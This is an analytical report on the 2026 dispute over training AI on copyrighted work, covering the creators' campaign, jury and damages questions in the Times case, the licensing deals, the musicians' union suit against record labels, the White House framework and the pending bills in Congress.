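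A campaign is more likely to sway jurors than a judge. If the case goes to trial in Manhattan, the jurors will come from the city and nearby counties, where the Times has many readers. The campaign's effect on them would probably still be weak. A trial in 2027 would start about a year or more after the first advertisements, and the court can ask potential jurors whether they subscribe to the Times or remember the campaign. Stein would instruct the jurors to consider only the evidence.

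Any influence on jurors would probably matter most when they set damages. The law allows a very wide range for each work, and jurors who see the defendant as a thief may well choose a higher figure. If the Times won on all its articles and Stein counted each separately, an extra $100 per article would add about $600 million.

Stein could also limit what the jurors hear. In 2013 a federal judge in Florida barred film studios from using the words "piracy", "theft" and "stealing" at trial in their copyright suit against Hotfile, a file-hosting service. The parties settled before the trial began. A similar order from Stein would stop the Times's lawyers from repeating the campaign's main accusation, stealing, in front of the jury, though some jurors might already have read it in the paper.

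## Licensing, and what the campaign asked of Washington

"A better way exists", the coalition told newspaper readers, and it left the details to its other documents. Its launch statement, its message to supporters and its founding principles contain four demands:

1. AI companies should get permission from the owners of the works they train on, normally by buying a licence on the open market.
2. There should be "a healthy enforcement environment", presumably meaning that owners can enforce the copyright law that already exists.
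3. Creators should keep the right to "opt out of GenAI training altogether".
4. Congress should not exempt AI training from copyright.

None of these requires Congress to pass a law. In the launch statement that Allegro printed, the organisers called licensing "consistent with established law", so in their view Washington only had to leave the law unchanged. That is a modest request if they are right about the law, but if the courts decide that training is fair use, the coalition will need a new statute to get either compulsory payment or a right to refuse.

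### Opting in and opting out

The third demand fits awkwardly with the first, because the usual opt-out rule treats silence as consent.

Suppose a photographer has 5,000 pictures online and has never heard of a developer that wants them. An opt-in rule requires the developer to find her and make an offer, while an opt-out rule requires her to find the developer, learn that it wants her pictures, object in a form its software recognises, and repeat this for every other developer. A notice on her own website won't cover the copies on a magazine's site. If she objects after training, the finished model won't change unless the developer retrains it. She can refuse under either rule, but she will often fail to do so under opt-out.

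British creators objected on these grounds in 2025, when their government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), they were concerned that owners would have to do the work of opting out, that it was unclear what developers would have to disclose, and that individuals and small businesses would be bargaining with much larger companies. In March 2026 the government announced that the exception was no longer its "preferred way forward", according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026* (2026). It decided to gather more evidence before changing the law, and to set up a Creative Content Exchange to test ways of selling licences.

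Some creators' groups have asked for an opt-out. The MEAA, an Australian union for media and creative workers, did so at a Senate committee hearing in July 2024 (Global Voices, 2026). It also wanted laws requiring companies to disclose what they had trained on and pay for work they had already used. An opt-out with those conditions is much better for creators than one without them, and the union may have thought it was the most it could get.

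The American coalition's demand that creators "retain" the right to opt out makes more sense if licences are collective. A body that licenses thousands of songs at once can't ask every songwriter about every buyer, so a songwriter who wants nothing to do with AI needs a way to withdraw. An opt-out could also help creators who don't own their work. Many of them never had that right, because a record company can generally license a recording it owns over the singer's objection, unless her contract forbids it. Read literally, the demand would let a singer overrule her own record company, but the record industry started the coalition and probably didn't intend that.

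### The deals

Many AI developers had licences by January 2026, so "A better way exists" is true. It is harder to show that every developer could do the same, or that creators do well out of it.

One of the most celebrated deals lasted less than four months. On 11 December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. The licence excluded actors' likenesses and voices. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. Roytburg (2025) covered the announcement for Fortune that day in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*.

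On 24 March 2026, two months after the advertisements, OpenAI said it was closing Sora and winding down its partnership with Disney. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), Disney was to receive stock warrants rather than cash for its characters. The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026) reports that the companies never finalised the agreement and exchanged no money.

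This deal did not settle a lawsuit, since Disney had sued Midjourney, not OpenAI. It was also a poor model for what the coalition wanted, because Disney's announcement covered what users could generate and did not mention training, and the $1 billion would have gone from the copyright owner to the AI company.

The record companies' deals came out of lawsuits that Universal, Warner and Sony filed against Suno and Udio in 2024. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* describes the settlements that followed. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to build a licensed AI music service. Warner settled with Udio in November and, days later, became the first of the three to settle with Suno. As part of that deal, Suno took over Warner's concert-listings service, Songkick. Udio's new service, reportedly called Starstruck,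 is supposed to let fans make covers, remixes and new songs based on artists who have opted in. That is close to what the coalition asked for, because artists are left out unless they agree to take part.

The terms of these deals are confidential. Even a leaked price would be hard to interpret, because a settlement mixes compensation for past copying with payment for future use. A developer that nobody is suing might pay much less.

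The settlements didn't end the litigation either. By July 2026, Sony had settled with neither company, and Universal was still suing Suno. Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Sony and Universal brought a new suit in September over Suno's v6 models, accusing the company of finding a roundabout way to train on unlicensed music.

News publishers have mostly signed deals without suing first. Nearly twenty media groups had licensed their work to OpenAI by December 2025, according to CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers under a subscription called Comet Plus. It said it would pay them based on how often people read their work in its Comet browser, how often the work appears in the browser's AI search results, and how often its AI agent uses the work to complete a task. Microsoft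 recruited the Associated Press, USA Today Co. and People Inc. for a marketplace where its Copilot would be the first buyer.

Perplexity and Microsoft are paying for articles that their products use in answers, and a company can count those uses. Training is harder to price, because the developer can't easily tell which articles made the model better. These deals are therefore better evidence of a market for fresh news than of one for training data.

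Signing with one AI company doesn't stop a publisher from suing another. USA Today Co. had deals with Perplexity and Microsoft before it sued OpenAI in October 2026, and the Times, which also sued OpenAI, licenses its work to Amazon. But in CJR's view, the vast majority of news publishers can afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit. The Reuters Institute describes a third option, in which publishers negotiate as a group.

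### Objections to licensing

A single contract with Universal covers an enormous catalogue, but the web has no comparable owner. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) says that requiring licences from copyright holders "could be difficult at scale". If it took one hour to find and pay each owner, a million owners would take about 500 people a year of full-time work. Some owners would be impossible to find. Meta had a similar problem with books when it found that publishers often didn't hold the rights it wanted to buy.

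Supporters of licensing reply that other industries solved this problem long ago. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* gives the example of a bar, which pays a fee to play background music and doesn't have to contact every songwriter. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes how the music business built an economy on working out who owns a song and who contributed to it. The campaign's defender in IPWatchdog argues that practical methods of large-scale licensing already exist, but can't get started for AI while developers insist on using work without paying. This is a good reply, because few companies will join a collective licence while they think they may get the same material free. The lack of such a licence today is therefore weak evidence that one couldn't work.

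Dividing the money would still be difficult. A collecting society can split a bar's fee according to how often the bar plays each song. But a developer trains a model on everything in its dataset, and there is no agreed way to measure how much one song or article contributed. Equal shares would be simple but might be tiny. If developers paid $1 billion a year into a pool covering 100 million works, each work would earn $10 a year.

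Giella also lists compulsory licensing among the options for Congress. Under such a system, a developer may use any work for a set fee. Developers wouldn't have to find owners and negotiate with them, and owners would be paid. But owners would lose the right to refuse, so the coalition could hardly accept it.

Hogg and Garcia worried mainly that only the richest developers could afford licences. Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, answers that large companies already have the advantage, because every input costs money and even unlicensed data is expensive to collect, clean and process on the scale that AI developers need. Its example is Anthropic, which hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. A start-up could not easily have copied Anthropic's programme of buying and scanning books.

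That is true, but another large cost could still widen the gap. The effect depends largely on how owners charge. An upfront fee of $10 million would shut out most start-ups, while 2% of revenue would cost them almost nothing until they had customers. The coalition has not said which it prefers.

Some critics worry more about people outside the AI industry. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McSherry and Noble (2026) argue in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that researchers, journalists, artists and people with disabilities also depend on fair use, and would suffer if a court narrowed it to rule against OpenAI. A judge could avoid some of this harm by ruling only on commercial chatbots, but a university laboratory with no legal budget may be unwilling to test whether the ruling covers it too.

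#### Lost licence fees as harm

The organisers wrote that by signing licences, AI companies had shown that they "know the law and recognize the market". Lawyers for copyright owners use a similar argument under the fourth fair use factor, counting the lost licence fee as harm to the market. Judge Chhabria rejected that argument as circular in the Meta case. By the same reasoning, a publisher could sell licences to quote novels in reviews and then claim that every critic who didn't buy one had harmed the market.

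Courts have partly solved this problem. In 1994 the Second Circuit ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a workable system for selling photocopying licences. The court counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", which excludes markets an owner has merely imagined. Judge Stein has to follow the Second Circuit's rulings, so new licences for AI training probably help the publishers suing OpenAI.

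How much the licences help the creators' case depends on why the buyers signed them. A company that signs to end a lawsuit, or to get fresh news for its search product, hasn't shown that it would pay for training alone. An anonymous reader of IPWatchdog concluded that the deals undermined the creators' case, since companies were buying licences even though others trained without them, which suggested that unlicensed training hadn't destroyed the market. This goes too far, because a market can survive and still be much smaller than it would have been.

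### Who gets the licence money

The day after the campaign began, Complete Music Update warned that creators and corporate rightsholders would agree about AI only until licence money began to arrive. On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a union with 70,000 members, sued Universal and Warner. The union and the trade body for the big record companies both belong to the Human Artistry Campaign.

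The AFM accuses the record companies of licensing thousands of recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the musicians who played on them. It alleges that the labels "received significant compensation" from the AI companies and withheld it from the players, according to the Miami Herald's *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*. The union doesn't know the amounts, and based its allegations about the payments on press reports and the companies' public statements.

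The suit is about a contract, not copyright. Session musicians normally play for a fee and own no rights in the recording, so copyright law gives them nothing to license. The AFM relies instead on Article 21 of its agreement with the major record companies. The union reads the article as requiring a company to notify it and pay the musicians whenever the company puts a recording to a "new use" that the agreement doesn't cover, and it considers AI training a new use.

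Universal argues that the article covers only new uses for which another AFM contract already sets a rate. For example, if a record company licenses an old recording for a film, the union's film contract can supply the rate, but no AFM contract sets a rate for AI training. Warner accused the union of using the courts to improve its position in contract talks already under way. Both companies asked Judge Edgardo Ramos to dismiss the case.

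According to Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, the AFM accused the companies of hypocrisy in its September reply. When the companies sued Suno and Udio in 2024, they complained that AI-generated music would "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists". The union said that once they had sold licences, they claimed to owe the musicians nothing. In a statement to reporters that PYMNTS carried, a Universal spokesperson said the company makes AI deals to ensure that "artists and songwriters" are paid. Both sides may be telling the truth, because star performers and songwriters usually have royalty contracts and session drummers usually don't.

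Ramos was still considering the motions in mid-September. If he dismisses the case, Houghton expects that the musicians will have to negotiate AI payments from scratch. If he lets it continue, the record companies may have to disclose their licences and every recording they handed over. Outsiders would then learn far more about the "better way" than the coalition has told them.

Universal may well be right about Article 21, since a judge can't easily apply a rate that nobody has agreed. But that wouldn't resolve the musicians' complaint. Licence fees go to the copyright owner, and anyone else's share depends on a contract they may have signed long before generative AI existed. The Anthropic settlement at least had a default split between authors and publishers and a judge supervising it, while private deals don't need either.

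The union joined the record companies in January in accusing the AI industry of theft, but by autumn it was demanding payment from those companies and had started its own campaign. AFM's *Human Made Human Paid* asks for consent, credit and compensation, with the slogan "If AI learns, we should earn!" The union planned to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Hollywood Records on 3 November.

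### The exemption the organisers feared

In a notice that the Writers Guild of Ireland passed on, the organisers warned supporters about an exemption but did not name a bill or a member of Congress.

The fear is easier to trace to lobbying than to legislation. *‘Progressive’ Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025) reported that the Chamber of Progress, a trade group supported by most of the largest technology platforms, urged the Trump administration in October 2025 to intervene in the copyright suits. OpenAI and Google had made their own appeals to the government some months earlier.

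House Republicans had also tried and failed to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defence bill at the end of 2025, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. The moratorium would not have changed federal copyright law, but Congress passes a defence bill every year, and opponents of a copyright exemption could reasonably worry that someone would attach one to it.

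No such exemption had become law by December 2026. Giella reviewed the copyright proposals in Congress in late November and listed none that would create one. There is little record of anyone in Congress having drafted an exemption by January.

### The White House

The administration set out its position on 20 March 2026, in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It made three points about training:

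- It believes that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", but accepts that others disagree and supports letting the courts decide.
- Congress should do nothing that would affect the courts' decision on fair use.
- Congress should consider letting rightsholders bargain collectively with AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability", but should not say when a licence is required.

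*Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that no official government publication had previously stated this view of training. The administration therefore gave the coalition the restraint it wanted but rejected its account of the law. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy awards, called the decision to leave the matter to the courts a concession to creators.

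The antitrust proposal could matter a good deal to small copyright owners. Competitors who agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law, so local newspapers can't safely set a joint fee for their archives. Protection from antitrust claims would remove that risk, but it wouldn't require AI companies to buy a licence. A collective licence for training would be hard to sell if the courts decided that training didn't require one.

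Two days before the framework appeared, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft law stating that unlicensed training is not fair use. This conflicts with the framework, in which the White House asks Congress to leave that question alone. The Copyright Alliance welcomed both documents in a single statement. Its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, agreed that judges should decide fair use because the Supreme Court has rejected "bright-line rules", but he also applauded Blackburn's provisions on training, which include such a rule. The Alliance seems to oppose Congress deciding the question only if Congress might decide that unlicensed training is fair use.

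In September the Justice Department filed its statement supporting OpenAI. Coke Morgan Stewart, a former deputy director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, wrote that this broke with the administration's "previously more balanced stance", in an article that Copyhype quoted. The administration had said in March that it would let the courts resolve the issue. The filing doesn't formally contradict the framework, since the court still decides, but in it the administration argues for how the court should rule.

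### The bills on the creators' side

Congress had several proposals from the other direction, and had enacted none of them by late November 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| COPIED Act | Make developers liable for some unlicensed training | Sent to a Senate committee in April 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Let people sue developers over unlicensed training | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
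| TRAIN Act | Let owners demand training records to see whether their work was used | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in January 2026 |
| CLEAR Act | Require notice of copyrighted works used in training, 30 days before a model's commercial release | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | State that unlicensed training is not fair use, and override state AI laws | Blackburn's discussion draft, March 2026 |

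The Human Artistry Campaign wanted more from Congress than "no new exemptions." It supported the COPIED Act, along with the RIAA and the News/Media Alliance, according to *2025 Developments* (2025), a survey in the Journal of the Copyright Society. It also backed the NO FAKES Act on copies of people's voices and faces.

The TRAIN and CLEAR bills are meant to help creators find out which AI developers have their work. An illustrator can't sell a licence, opt out or sue if she doesn't know who has her pictures. PPC Land explains that the TRAIN Act would give her a subpoena procedure, a legal way to demand records. The CLEAR Act would require developers to give notice and let owners sue those that failed to do so. More than 25 creators' groups support the CLEAR Act, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis’ Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (2026).

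These two bills are probably the easiest to reconcile with the White House's position because they would leave fair use to the courts, but they could still fail. Chen, in an article for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, thinks President Trump might veto the TRAIN Act because his administration dislikes regulation. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected Senator Josh Hawley's AI Accountability bill to struggle because it would expose developers to many private lawsuits.

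A few states already require some disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, according to LexBlog. This summary may not tell the illustrator whether her own pictures are included. The rule may not last, because the White House wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), though the effect on California's rule would depend on the final wording.

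The advertisements can't have produced most of these proposals, because the COPIED Act, Hawley's bill and the Senate version of the TRAIN Act all date from 2025, before the campaign began. Schiff and his Republican colleague John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act about three weeks after the launch, but neither that timing nor the press coverage shows that they acted because of the campaign. IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026) mentions it only as background.

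Congress spent much of 2026 on other things. A House subcommittee's hearing on copyright and the internet on 30 June concentrated on pirate websites and AI copies of people, according to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026). Congress was also stuck on other AI issues. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

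Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Giella thinks the next Congress might be the first to deal with AI and copyright comprehensively, but it could also keep waiting for the courts.
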